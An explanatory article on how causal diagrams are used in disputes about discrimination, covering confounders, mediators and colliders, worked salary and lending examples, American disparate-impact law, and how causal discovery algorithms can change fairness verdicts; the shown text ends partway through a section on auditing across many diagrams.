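# Causal diagrams and disagreement about discrimination: confounders, mediators and what counts as unfair

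## What is a causal diagram, and why use one to argue about discrimination?

A causal diagram is a drawing of what somebody thinks causes what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the person drawing believes the first affects the second. Statisticians call this a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. It is directed because every connection has an arrowhead, and acyclic because no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Researchers use DAGs to work out which comparisons in their data can support a claim about cause and effect. This practice is most established in medicine. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) describes DAGs as increasingly recommended for studies that observe patients without experimenting on them.

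DAGs are also used in arguments about discrimination, which often start from a figure that nobody disputes. *Explaining, and Explaining Away, Inequality* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example that women have lower average incomes than men. Women also work fewer hours on average, and more of them work in low-paying occupations. One person wants to compare men and women with the same job and hours, because otherwise the comparison is between people in different situations. Another replies that the differences in jobs and hours are a large part of the problem, and that holding them equal explains the inequality away. They accept the same numbers but disagree about what produced them and which of the causes are unfair. A diagram can make at least the first disagreement explicit.

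### Disparity and discrimination

Here, a disparity is any difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is wrong. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) uses the word only for effects that include at least one unjustified link. An accusation of discrimination is a claim that a protected attribute (the characteristic the complaint is about, such as race or sex) made a difference it should not have made.

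Suppose two firms each hire 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. At one, a manager throws away applications with a woman's name at the top. At the other, nobody looks at names, but the job requires a lorry licence, and fewer of the women have one. The two firms have the same hiring rates for different reasons. Whether the firm with the licence rule has done anything wrong depends on whether the job needs the licence, why fewer women have it, and how much responsibility the firm has for that. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) argue in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish between the mechanisms that could have produced a disparity, even with unlimited data.

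American courts independently reached a similar view. In *Wards Cove* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that those percentages were not enough to make out a case, citing "the myriad of innocent causes" that can unbalance a workforce. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes that phrase in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

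The absence of a disparity doesn't rule out discrimination either. If a firm hires men and women at equal rates even though the women who apply are much better qualified, it may well be rejecting women because they are women. Whether the law covers discrimination without measurable harm to a group is an open question in the United States. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to consider whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, as Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*.

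### Nodes, arrows and paths

An example with no quarrel attached comes from Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025), in *D-separation for applied researchers*. Sex and childhood nutrition both affect a person's height, and height affects whether that person plays basketball:

nutrition → height ← sex

height → basketball

The variables are the nodes of the diagram. A path is any route from one node to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. If all the arrows on a path point the same way, the path represents an effect of the first variable on the last. Leaving out an arrow directly from nutrition to basketball means assuming that nutrition affects basketball only through height. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, and it is easier to overlook.

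Every path consists of some mixture of three patterns.

The simplest structure is a chain, such as nutrition → height → basketball. Well-fed children grow taller, and tall people play more basketball, so nutrition and basketball are correlated. Height is a mediator here, which means a variable that carries some or all of one variable's effect on another. In this diagram, it carries all of the effect.

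In a fork, two arrows leave the same variable. In the basketball example, tall people also hit their heads on door frames more often, which gives the diagram basketball ← height → bumped head. Basketball players will therefore have more bumps than other people, even though playing basketball doesn't cause them. Height is a confounder here, which is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

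A collider is a common effect of two variables, as in sex → height ← nutrition. If it isn't controlled for, it produces no association between its causes, so sex and nutrition can both influence height and still be unrelated.

Height has now been a mediator, a confounder and a collider in the same diagram. A variable's role depends on which two other variables someone wants to relate.

### What adjusting does

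Adjusting for a variable, or controlling for it, means comparing groups within each level of that variable and then averaging the comparisons. To adjust for height, we compare players with non-players among people 160 centimetres tall, then among people 170 centimetres tall, and so on, and average the results, weighting each height by how common it is.

Controlling for height is the right approach in the example of basketball and bumped heads. Among people of equal height, players have no more bumps than anyone else, so the misleading association disappears.

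The association between nutrition and playing basketball also disappears among people of equal height, but this association reflected a real effect. An analyst who concluded that feeding children better would not produce more basketball players would be wrong, because feeding them better makes them taller. Comparing people of equal height does not measure the total effect, which is everything that changing one variable does to another by all causal routes. It does correctly show that nutrition has no direct effect, meaning one that bypasses height.

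Adjusting for a collider creates an association between unrelated variables. Hartwig and colleagues give the example of looking only at tall people. Undernourished women are rarely tall, so a tall woman is more likely than a tall man to have been well fed, and sex now appears to be related to nutrition. The same thing happens if you toss two fair coins many times and keep only the tosses that gave exactly one head. In those tosses, the second coin always shows the opposite of the first. The coins are still independent, and the association comes only from selecting which tosses to keep.

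Looking only at basketball players would have a similar effect, because playing is a consequence of height. People can adjust for a collider in this way without meaning to, and without running a regression, when their data cover only those who got through some filter. In an example from the Carnegie Mellon notes, a university admits people on test scores, grades and references. The students it admits with low scores will tend to be strong on the rest, so the scores look like worse predictors of success than they are.

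The arithmetic of adjustment is the same whatever the causal pattern, and the data give little indication of which pattern is present. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) illustrates this with invented data sets. The third variable is a confounder in one and a collider in another. Its correlation with the outcome is about 0.8 in both, yet an analyst should adjust for the confounder and not for the collider. The diagram distinguishes the two cases, but Hartwig and colleagues acknowledge that all the rules about adjusting assume the diagram is correct. They call drawing it the most important step and often the hardest, and they think the correctness of any real diagram is nearly always open to debate.

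### Interventions, equations and counterfactuals

A doctor who gets many visits from a drug company's sales staff tends to prescribe more of the company's drugs. This observation doesn't show whether the visits increase prescriptions, since the staff may prefer to visit doctors who would have prescribed the drugs anyway. To find out, the company would have to intervene, for example by choosing at random which doctors get a visit. An intervention sets the value of a variable from outside. To show this on the diagram, we delete every arrow that leads into that variable and keep the others. The assumption that one variable can be changed without changing the other mechanisms is called modularity.

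Arrows show what depends on what but not by how much. For that, each variable needs a structural equation, a rule that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. Take just nutrition and height, and suppose that a score from 0 to 5 measures how well a child ate:

height in centimetres = 150 + 4 × nutrition score + *U*

*U* stands for everything else that affects height, such as sex, genes and illness, and averages zero across the population. The equation describes an effect in one direction only. Raising the score by one point adds four centimetres to height, but putting someone in thick-soled shoes doesn't change what they ate as a child.

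The equation can now answer three different questions. The first is how tall people with a score of 2 are on average, and the answer is 158 centimetres. The second is how tall people would be on average if a school-meals programme raised everyone's score to 5. The answer is 170 centimetres, and this kind of change is called an intervention. The third is how tall one woman, who had a score of 2 and is 163 centimetres tall, would have been with a score of 5. The equation gives an average of 158 for people with her score, so her own *U* must be 5. Keeping her *U* the same and changing her score to 5 gives 150 + 20 + 5 = 175 centimetres. This is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person had something been different. The result is higher than the average of 170 because it includes her *U* of 5.

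Nobody can check the figure of 175, because she had only one childhood. Its accuracy depends on the equation being right about her, not just right on average.

A diagram with an equation for each variable is a structural causal model. Plečko and Bareinboim give the standard formal definition, which has four parts: the background variables (here *U* and whatever determines nutrition), the variables inside the model (nutrition and height), the functions that determine the variables inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. These four parts are enough to compute any counterfactual by the steps just shown. Complaints of discrimination are very often counterfactual, such as the claim that a woman would have got the job if she had been a man. But it is much less clear that we can change a person's sex or race in an equation as we can change a nutrition score.

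### How the diagrams reached discrimination

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes two kinds of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment is intentional harm to someone because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, regardless of intent. For example, a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall excludes far more women than men. The employer has to show that the work requires that height, and may still lose if shorter people could do the job with a step stool.

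The Office of Legal Counsel challenged that second idea in June 2026, when it concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional and that the doctrine properly covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

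The two ideas can be matched roughly to parts of a diagram. Disparate treatment is an arrow straight from the protected attribute to the decision, and disparate impact is the routes through other variables. Plečko and Bareinboim build on roughly this match. It is useful, but an arrow represents influence, not motive. If a manager marks women down without realising it, the diagram has a direct arrow from gender to the decision, even though the manager may not have intended to treat women differently.

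The geneticist Sewall Wright was using "path diagrams" by 1921, and social scientists took them up in the 1960s, at first only for linear equations like the one for height. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, showed how to define the effect carried by a chosen set of paths without assuming linearity. In an example about hiring, Pearl quotes a federal appeals court, which said in 1996 that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the ...". Pearl reads this as a question about the direct effect alone, excluding any effect through qualifications. That reading is reasonable for disparate treatment, but in disparate-impact cases the parties dispute the qualification itself, and have done so since *Griggs* (1971), where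 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose job criteria screened out Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance.

Computer scientists working on automated decisions began using Pearl's tools about fifteen years later. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, counted any effect that reaches the decision through "redlining attributes" as indirect discrimination. These are variables, such as a postcode, that can stand in for race. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, defined discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects, which are effects carried by a chosen set of paths. They declined to say in general which paths those are, calling the choice a "domain specific issue". For example, a path from gender through a test result to a hiring decision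 may be discriminatory for one job and acceptable for another.

Anyone who uses a causal diagram in a dispute about discrimination has to settle which diagram to use, which paths in it count as unfair, and who decides. The Carnegie Mellon notes draw a diagram for sex and income and acknowledge that other people would draw it differently, control for different things and reach different conclusions. Two people who agree on every arrow between sex and pay can still disagree about whether the path through occupation justifies a pay gap or is part of the discrimination. A hospital checking its own payroll has some reason to compare surgeons with surgeons and nurses with nurses, since how women came to be nurses is largely outside its control. But the hospital also recruits staff and sets its own rules on family leave, so in choosing that comparison it would be deciding how far its own responsibility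 extends.

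## Why does it matter whether a factor is drawn as a confounder or a mediator?

A hospital that compares surgeons only with surgeons is adjusting for occupation. If occupation is a confounder, this takes a misleading association out of the pay gap. If occupation is a mediator, it takes out part of the effect that the complaint may be about. The choice can even reverse the gap. Suppose that a firm has two groups of 100 employees and pays them these salaries:

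| | Non-managers | Managers | Average for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people at €3,100 | 20 people at €5,850 | €3,650 |
| Group B | 60 people at €3,000 | 40 people at €5,500 | €4,000 |

The last column is calculated from the others. For group A it is 0.8 × 3,100 + 0.2 × 5,850 = 3,650, and for group B it is 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 5,500 = 4,000. So group A earns €350 less on average.

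Yet A's non-managers earn €100 more than B's, and its managers earn €350 more. Group A still earns less overall because it has half as many managers as B, and managers earn far more than other staff. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To adjust for management, we weight the two comparisons by how common each level is among all 200 employees. Of these, 140 (70%) are not managers and 60 (30%) are:

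0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 350 = 175

After adjustment, group A earns €175 more. The gap would be €150 if weighted by A's mix of jobs and €200 if weighted by B's, so the weights change its size but not its direction.

### Which gap is the effect?

Both figures describe the payroll correctly. Which of them is the total effect of being in group A depends on the arrow between group and management. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, define a total effect by comparing two interventions, one that gives everybody one value of the attribute and one that gives everybody the other. Applied to average salaries, with E for an average and do(A) for an intervention that puts everybody in group A, the definition is:

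total effect = E[salary | do(A)] − E[salary | do(B)]

Suppose first that management is a mediator:

group → management → salary

group → salary

No arrow leads into "group", so the intervention has no arrows to delete. People put into group A would become managers as often as the people already there, which is 20% of the time. With *m* for the job level, P for a share of people and Σ for adding up over the levels, their average salary would be:

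E[salary | do(A)] = Σ E[salary | A, *m*] × P(*m* | A) = 0.8 × 3,100 + 0.2 × 5,850 = 3,650

This is the average in the table. The same goes for group B, and the total effect is the unadjusted gap of −€350.

Now reverse one arrow, so that management is a confounder:

group ← management → salary

group → salary

This time the intervention deletes the arrow from management to group. Moving people into group A would leave their jobs as they are, with 30% of them managers:

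E[salary | do(A)] = Σ E[salary | A, *m*] × P(*m*) = 0.7 × 3,100 + 0.3 × 5,850 = 3,925

This is the adjustment formula. It gives €3,750 for group B, and the total effect is +€175. The two calculations use the same four salaries and differ only in whether they weight them by the share of managers in each group or among everyone. Both assume that the diagram leaves out no other common cause.

Suppose group A is women and group B is men. A promotion doesn't change anybody's sex, so the arrow can't run from management to group. If being a woman makes promotion less likely, management is a mediator and women lose €350 in total. Anyone who reports the €175 as the whole effect of being a woman is treating the shortage of women managers as unrelated to their sex. The €175 is still useful for splitting the total into direct and indirect parts.

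Suppose instead that group A is people who exercise regularly and group B is people who don't. If managers exercise less because they have less time, the arrow runs from management to group. People who exercise then earn less on average because fewer of them are managers, not because exercising kept them from being promoted. The effect of exercise is the €175, and reporting the €350 instead would discourage people from a habit that raises their pay.

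### How can anything confound a trait held from birth?

The example of women's pay suggests that everything researchers measure later in a person's life must be a mediator or irrelevant, because nothing in that life comes before sex or race. The epidemiologists Kaufman and Cooper made this argument about race, and Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018) repeat it in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* as a warning against adjusting for too much.

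*The Impact of Neighborhood-level Racial and Economic Segregation on Low-Risk Cesarean Delivery*, a study of American births, applies the rule. It treats education, insurance and prenatal care as potential mediators because none of the factors it measured could cause a mother's race. It says the mother's age is "by definition" not a confounder, but still adjusts for it because age is associated with caesareans and differed between the racial groups.

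Race doesn't affect how old someone is, so a difference in age between racial groups must have some other source. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard template for fairness problems allows for this by separating mediators from confounders, which the protected attribute doesn't influence. They describe the association between race and age among criminal defendants as spurious, meaning that it isn't an effect of race. A woman's age when she gives birth is harder to classify. If race affects her schooling and income, and these affect when she has children, then her age at the birth is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it hides part of race's effect.

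Plečko and Bareinboim also give the zip code as an example of a confounder, but Zhang, Wu and Wu count effects through the zip code as indirect discrimination. In a city where landlords have turned away Black tenants, an adult's race has influenced their address, so the address is a mediator. A child's first address is different because it depended on the parents.

**Family history.** Parents are the most obvious source of confounding for race. Their race affects their child's race, and it has also affected what they could earn and own:

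parents' race → child's race → child's adult income

parents' race → family wealth → child's adult income

In this diagram, Black and white adults differ in income partly because of how people have treated them and partly because of what their parents had. The parents' race affects both the child's race and the family's wealth at birth. Adjusting for that wealth is enough to block the second route, leaving the effect of the child's own race. Wealth in adulthood would need a different place in the diagram, because by then the child's own race has had decades to affect it. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues similarly say that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, while its role as a mediator becomes clearer in adulthood.

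VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, interpret the adjusted gap without imagining a change in anyone's race. They argue that, in some contexts, the gap that remains after adjusting for early-life socioeconomic status is the gap that would remain if racial groups had the same distribution of that status. The adjusted gap is then relevant to policy questions, such as how much inequality would be left if childhood poverty no longer differed by race.

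Nuru-Jeter and colleagues point out that adjusting for socioeconomic position as a confounder can make the estimated effect of race too small, because the adjustment removes what race did through income and education. The estimate may also be too large, because socioeconomic position is poorly measured. In the United States, for example, minority families have a fraction of the net worth of white families with the same income, so adjusting for income alone doesn't make their circumstances equal.

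Many researchers don't explain which role they have in mind. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed the empirical articles published from 2013 to 2016 in two leading American journals of public health and epidemiology. Of 1,200 articles in one journal, 799 used race or socioeconomic position as a control variable, and 266 of those gave an explicit reason. In the other journal, use of these controls rose from 52% of articles in 2013 to 82% in 2016, while the share giving a reason fell from 39% to 22%.

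There is also a moral objection to treating family history as background. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, repeat an example about a decision-maker who may not use a person's race but may use the race of that person's mother. Almost nobody would call that fair. To rule it out, people who build these models usually require that the causes of a protected attribute be protected too. But if we count the parents' race as part of the protected attribute, family wealth becomes a mediator again, because an arrow now runs from the attribute to wealth. The arrows among parents, wealth and child are the same as before, but the claim of discrimination now covers the parents' generation as well as the child's.

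Family history matters much less for sex than for race. Fawkes and colleagues treat birth sex in a whole population as close to random, so that the population resembles a large randomised trial. They think this assumption would be far less reasonable for race. But data on discrimination usually cover only a selected group, such as applicants, employees or people the police have stopped.

In a hypothetical population of 100 men and 100 women, half of each group is determined. All the determined people apply to law school. Of the others, 40 of the 50 men apply but only 10 of the 50 women do, because people discourage women from studying law. The applicants are then 90 men, of whom 56% are determined, and 60 women, of whom 83% are. Sex and determination are unrelated in the population but related among applicants, because applying is a collider and the data include only applicants.

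Determination now has to be treated like a confounder, even though it doesn't affect anyone's sex. If determination helps people do well, a law school that admits men and women at equal rates may be treating the women worse. Comparing equally determined men and women would correct for this, but admissions files don't usually record determination.

According to Fawkes and colleagues, the problem would disappear only if changing a person's sex multiplied their chance of being in the data by the same factor, whatever their other characteristics. In the example, being a woman makes no difference to a determined person's chance of applying and cuts anyone else's by three quarters, so the condition fails. They doubt that the condition holds in general. They consider men at college in the 1950s, many of whom would never have gone had they been born female. A model fitted only to students would give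 each of those men a female counterpart with an ordinary female student's grades, although the likelier counterpart has no college grades.

### Starting the clock later

Both of those sources of confounding take birth as the starting point. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, instead propose studying the effect of a person's race or sex as somebody else perceives it. An experimenter can't change a job applicant's sex on the day of the interview, but can show an employer the same application under a man's or a woman's name. Perception also happens at a particular time, so an analysis of hiring can start at a relevant point in a person's career instead of at birth.

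Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, explains how this works in a lawsuit over pay. The effect of sex is the difference between a woman's actual salary and the salary she would have had if the firm had perceived her as a man. An analyst should compare men and women who are alike in whatever was already settled when the firm first perceived their sex. Anything settled later may be a result of that perception, so adjusting for it could conceal discrimination.

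Schooling changes its role as a result:

sex → schooling → salary

sex → perceived sex → salary

If the question is about the effect of sex from birth, schooling is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect being measured. Adjusting for schooling has a different role when the question is about the effect of perceived sex. A person's sex affects both their schooling and how the employer perceives them. This common cause creates a misleading route between perceived sex and the outcome, which runs through schooling instead of the employer's perception, and adjusting for schooling blocks it. Two people can therefore agree on every arrow in the diagram but disagree about whether to adjust for schooling, because they have different estimands, the quantities their analyses set out to measure.

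Two critics of Greiner's approach, Willborn and Paetzold, objected that an employer may value the same education differently in a man and a woman, which makes it hard to say whether education is background. Greiner replied that the amount of education and the value the employer puts on it are separate variables. Years of schooling are background because they predate the job application. The firm puts a value on those years after it has perceived the applicant's sex, so adjusting for that value would be like adjusting for lung cancer in a study of whether smoking kills. This seems right, and it applies to much of what employers record. Greiner treats a supervisor's evaluation score the same way when the supervisor's view of the worker could depend on the worker's sex.

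Whether such a score is background also depends on whose decisions we are examining, which Greiner calls the "tug-of-war" problem. Suppose again that group A in the salary table is women, and that a new owner buys the firm, keeps everybody in the same job and sets all the salaries in the table. If the complaint is about the new owner, rank is background, because the previous owner decided who became a manager. The adjusted figure applies, and the new owner pays women €175 more than comparable men. If the previous owner had made the promotions and set those same salaries, rank would be a mediator and the firm would have cost women €350.

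Even that assumes that the men and women arrived at the firm with similar backgrounds. If they differed in schooling, the comparison for the previous owner should be between men and women with equal schooling, whatever their rank, so neither of the table's two gaps would be correct.

Criminal trials show that a later starting point doesn't remove the problem of selection. Greiner considers how the race of a murder victim affects a jury's choice between death and life imprisonment. The jury knows the victim's race before it decides on guilt, and it passes sentence only if it convicts. If juries convict on weaker evidence when the victim is white, the cases that reach sentencing will differ by the victim's race, and an analyst could mistake an effect on convictions for an effect on sentences. Greiner proposes studying only the cases in which the same jury would have convicted regardless of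 the victim's race. The analyst has to estimate which cases those are, because only the actual verdict can be observed.

The approach also needs an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says that it suits a jury or a single firm being sued, but not "the set of all employers in the United States". A national labour market has no single moment of first perception, and each employer sees the results of what earlier employers did. On this account, the method cannot estimate the effect of gender on salaries nationwide, which is the pay gap people argue about most. Whether perceived race can be a separate cause at all is also disputed. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that it cannot, because people often perceive race and other relevant features together.

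Even with a single decision-maker, starting the analysis at first perception excuses them from everything that happened earlier. Greiner acknowledges this in *Timing Is Everything* and thinks that American law sometimes accepts it and sometimes doesn't. An employer usually isn't responsible for the schools its applicants went to, so a study of its hiring can take their education as given. Greiner contrasts this with a university that spends less on women's sports teams because its female students show less interest in sport. Even if they really are less interested, we may think that earlier stereotyping shaped their interest and that the university ought to help undo this. In that case, we can't adjust for interest in sport, even though it formed before the university first saw the students.

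## Can data show which diagram is right?

Two people who disagree about whether management is a mediator or a confounder may hope that a larger payroll would settle the matter. It can't. Write *x* for the group, *z* for management and *y* for salary. Complete records would give their joint distribution, which is the share of employees with each combination of the three. If management is a mediator, the diagram builds up these shares in the order group, management, salary:

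P(*x*) × P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

If management is a confounder, it comes before group:

P(*z*) × P(*x* | *z*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The last factor is the same in both lines. The first two factors multiply to P(*x*, *z*) in both lines, which is the share of employees with a given group and job level. For example, 20 of the 200 employees in the salary table are managers in group A, a share of 0.1. Half of all employees are in group A, and 20% of those are managers, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. We can also start with the managers, who are 30% of all employees. A third of them are in group A, which gives 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1.

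Both diagrams fit any possible payroll perfectly, because we can factor any joint distribution of three variables in either order. Records from a million employees would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't favour either diagram. Yet the total effect of being in group A is −€350 under one diagram and +€175 under the other.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that models with opposite arrows can describe the same data. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that the calculations researchers run in practice are identical for mediation and confounding.

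### What data can rule out

Data can count against a diagram that leaves an arrow out. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south. Of the applicants who belong to a certain church, 30% live in the north, compared with 80% of everyone else. If the lender ignores religion, it approves 49% of the members (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40) and 64% of the others. Here are two diagrams of this:

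membership → district → loan

membership ← district → loan

Neither diagram has an arrow directly between membership and the loan, so both imply that members and non-members from the same district get loans equally often. Anyone with the lender's files can check that. If members and non-members in the north had different approval rates, both diagrams would be wrong. The payroll diagrams implied no such equality because they had an arrow between every pair of variables.

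Even if the prediction holds, we can't choose between these two diagrams. Landlords in the north may turn church members away, in which case district is a mediator and membership lowers the chance of a loan by 15 percentage points. Or people in the south may take up their neighbours' religion, in which case district is a confounder and membership has no effect on the loan.

A set of diagrams that imply the same independences is a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved that two diagrams belong to the same class exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, regardless of the arrows' direction, and have the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. The two loan diagrams meet both conditions, as does a third in which the loan affects the district and the district affects membership. When three variables are all linked to one another, as in the payroll example,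 the class contains all six possible diagrams.

Data can reveal which way the arrows point at a collider. In the basketball example, sex and childhood nutrition were unrelated in the whole population but related among people of the same height. No chain or fork produces that pattern, so both arrows must point into height if there are no hidden common causes.

An analyst doesn't have to choose between the diagrams in a class if they all give the same answer. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) applies this to counterfactual fairness, which requires a predictor to treat each person as it would have if their protected attribute had been different. The method selects variables that the attribute doesn't affect in any diagram in the class. In one simulation with ten variables, where an algorithm estimated the class from data, this cut the measured unfairness from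 0.264 to 0.079 but made the predictions less accurate.

### Time order, experiments and subject knowledge

Causes come before their effects, so dates can rule out arrows. If church members joined before they moved to their present district, the arrow must run from membership to district. The next arrow must then run from district to loan, because reversing it would create a collider that the data have excluded. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) shows that ordering variables in time can determine the direction of arrows even between variables from the same period, and that separating out the earliest variables helps most.

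Time order only rules out arrows from later variables to earlier ones. As *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) points out, it doesn't affect whether two variables are linked. Many data sets also record everything on one day, so a lender's files may show an applicant's religion and address without showing which came first. And dates don't rule out hidden common causes, which are also a problem in Berkeley's graduate admissions figures.

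An experiment can distinguish between diagrams that observation can't. Suppose the city gives randomly chosen people in the south a voucher to move north. If membership affects where people live but not the reverse, the vouchers won't change anyone's religion. If people take up their neighbours' religion, some of those who move will leave the church. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) treats an experiment as an extra node with an arrow into whatever it changes. If membership affects district, then district is a collider, with arrows coming in from both the voucher and membership. If district affects membership, the arrows form a chain from voucher to district to membership. The two diagrams are therefore no longer equivalent.

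Researchers can't assign people a sex or race. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call this a practical difficulty, because establishing that a protected attribute affects a decision generally requires manipulating it. An audit study, which sends employers matched applications under men's and women's names, can test the arrow from perceived sex to a job offer, but it gives no information about the arrows between sex, schooling and occupation.

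The remaining option is to use knowledge of the subject, but few arrows are as easy to settle this way as the one between sex and promotion, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different DAGs. Some researchers now ask language models to supply this knowledge. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drew diagrams of Alzheimer's disease from descriptions of 11 variables. In the reference diagram, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. The model was questioned in three ways, with five runs each, and 12 of the 15 diagrams led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of sex. The method that gave the most accurate diagrams overall was wrong all five times because it left out the arrow from sex to brain volume. The usual measure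 of accuracy counts this as one mistake among 19 arrows, but in a fairness analysis it removes the whole effect of sex on the test score. A stronger model might well have drawn the arrow, but a good overall score wouldn't show that it had.

### How discovery algorithms work

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover a diagram from the data. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes the main ones. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent, either in the whole data set or among cases with the same values of some other variables. Then it looks for colliders and fills in any other arrows whose direction follows from them.

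With the lender's files, PC would delete the link between membership and the loan, because the two are independent within each district. It had to hold district fixed to find this, so district isn't a collider. No other rule applies, and the output is a diagram without arrowheads:

membership — district — loan

This is the correct answer, since it represents the whole equivalence class, but it leaves open whether the church members have a complaint.

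Unlike PC, the GES algorithm starts with no links. It repeatedly adds the link that most improves a score for how well the diagram fits the data, then removes links when doing so improves the score. PC and GES both assume that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. FCI doesn't make that assumption, but it leaves more arrowheads undecided. With unlimited data, PC and GES produce the same class of diagrams, but on real samples their results may differ.

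All three also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the structure of the diagram makes them so. Effects that happen to cancel out break this assumption. Verma and Pearl cite the standard defence that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. That defence is weaker for discrimination, because an employer that watches its hiring rates can produce a cancellation on purpose. The firm in the earlier example hires men and women at equal rates although the women are much better qualified. Sex and hiring are independent in its records, so PC deletes the link between them. Because the two are related among equally qualified people, PC then makes qualifications a collider, with one arrow from sex and another from being hired. A rule about time order would block the absurd arrow from being hired to qualifications, but it wouldn't restore the arrow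 from sex to hiring.

Some algorithms can choose between diagrams in the same class by making stronger assumptions. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and that the random variation in the data doesn't follow a bell curve. Under those conditions, the variation that the supposed cause doesn't explain is independent of that cause only when the arrow points the right way. But Glymour and colleagues say that direction is hard to recover from variables with only a few possible values. Protected attributes such as sex and race are usually recorded that way.

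### When the choice of algorithm changes the verdict

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues ran several of these algorithms on datasets that fairness researchers often use. One was COMPAS, a set of court records from Broward County, Florida, named after a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The variables were race, sex, age, prior convictions and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. PC and FCI drew an arrow directly from race to reoffending, but GES and a fourth algorithm didn't. Binkytė and colleagues regard any direct effect as discriminatory, so by their definition, whether the data show direct discrimination depends on which algorithm is used.

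Estimates from a single algorithm, PC, varied too. The researchers counted paths that ran only through age or sex as indirect discrimination, and any path through prior convictions as explained. PC left the race–age and race–sex links without arrowheads. With both arrows pointing away from race, indirect discrimination against non-white defendants was 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed the estimate to −0.064, which is discrimination in favour of those defendants. Both diagrams belong to the same equivalence class, so no amount of further data on these five variables would favour either.

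This swing comes partly from choosing between two implausible arrows, since race and age don't affect each other. The outcome is also a record of reoffending rather than a court decision, so the figures show how sensitive the method is but provide little evidence about discrimination in Broward County.

The Adult data, American census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, gave steadier total effects. In the diagrams from GES, the total effect of sex was 0.196 or 0.157, depending on the arrow between sex and age. Indirect discrimination through age and marital status was much less certain, ranging from −0.003 to 0.184 in the diagrams from PC and FCI. Neither PC nor GES drew a direct arrow from sex to income, but both did when *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) ran them on a wider selection of variables from the same data.

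An expert's diagram can differ just as much from one discovered by an algorithm. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the records of 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. In the diagram produced by the FCI algorithm, all but one of the expert's mediators became confounders. The estimated direct effect of gender was −6.9% with the expert's diagram and +3.2% with FCI's, though neither was clearly different from zero. It is hard to see how diabetes could be a common cause of a patient's gender and death, which counts against FCI's diagram. But the expert's diagram came from one person and the medical literature, and it contained loops, which a DAG can't have.

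### Auditing across many diagrams

If nobody can pick one diagram, an auditor could test a decision system against all the plausible ones. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) do this in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They bootstrap the data, drawing 100 random resamples, and run a discovery algorithm on each. They list every diagram in each resulting equivalence class and fit equations to each diagram. Then they compute what each person's other characteristics would have been with a different protected attribute, and count how often the classifier's decision changes.

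They measure disagreement among the diagrams by entropy. If an arrow appears in a share *p* of the diagrams, its entropy is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

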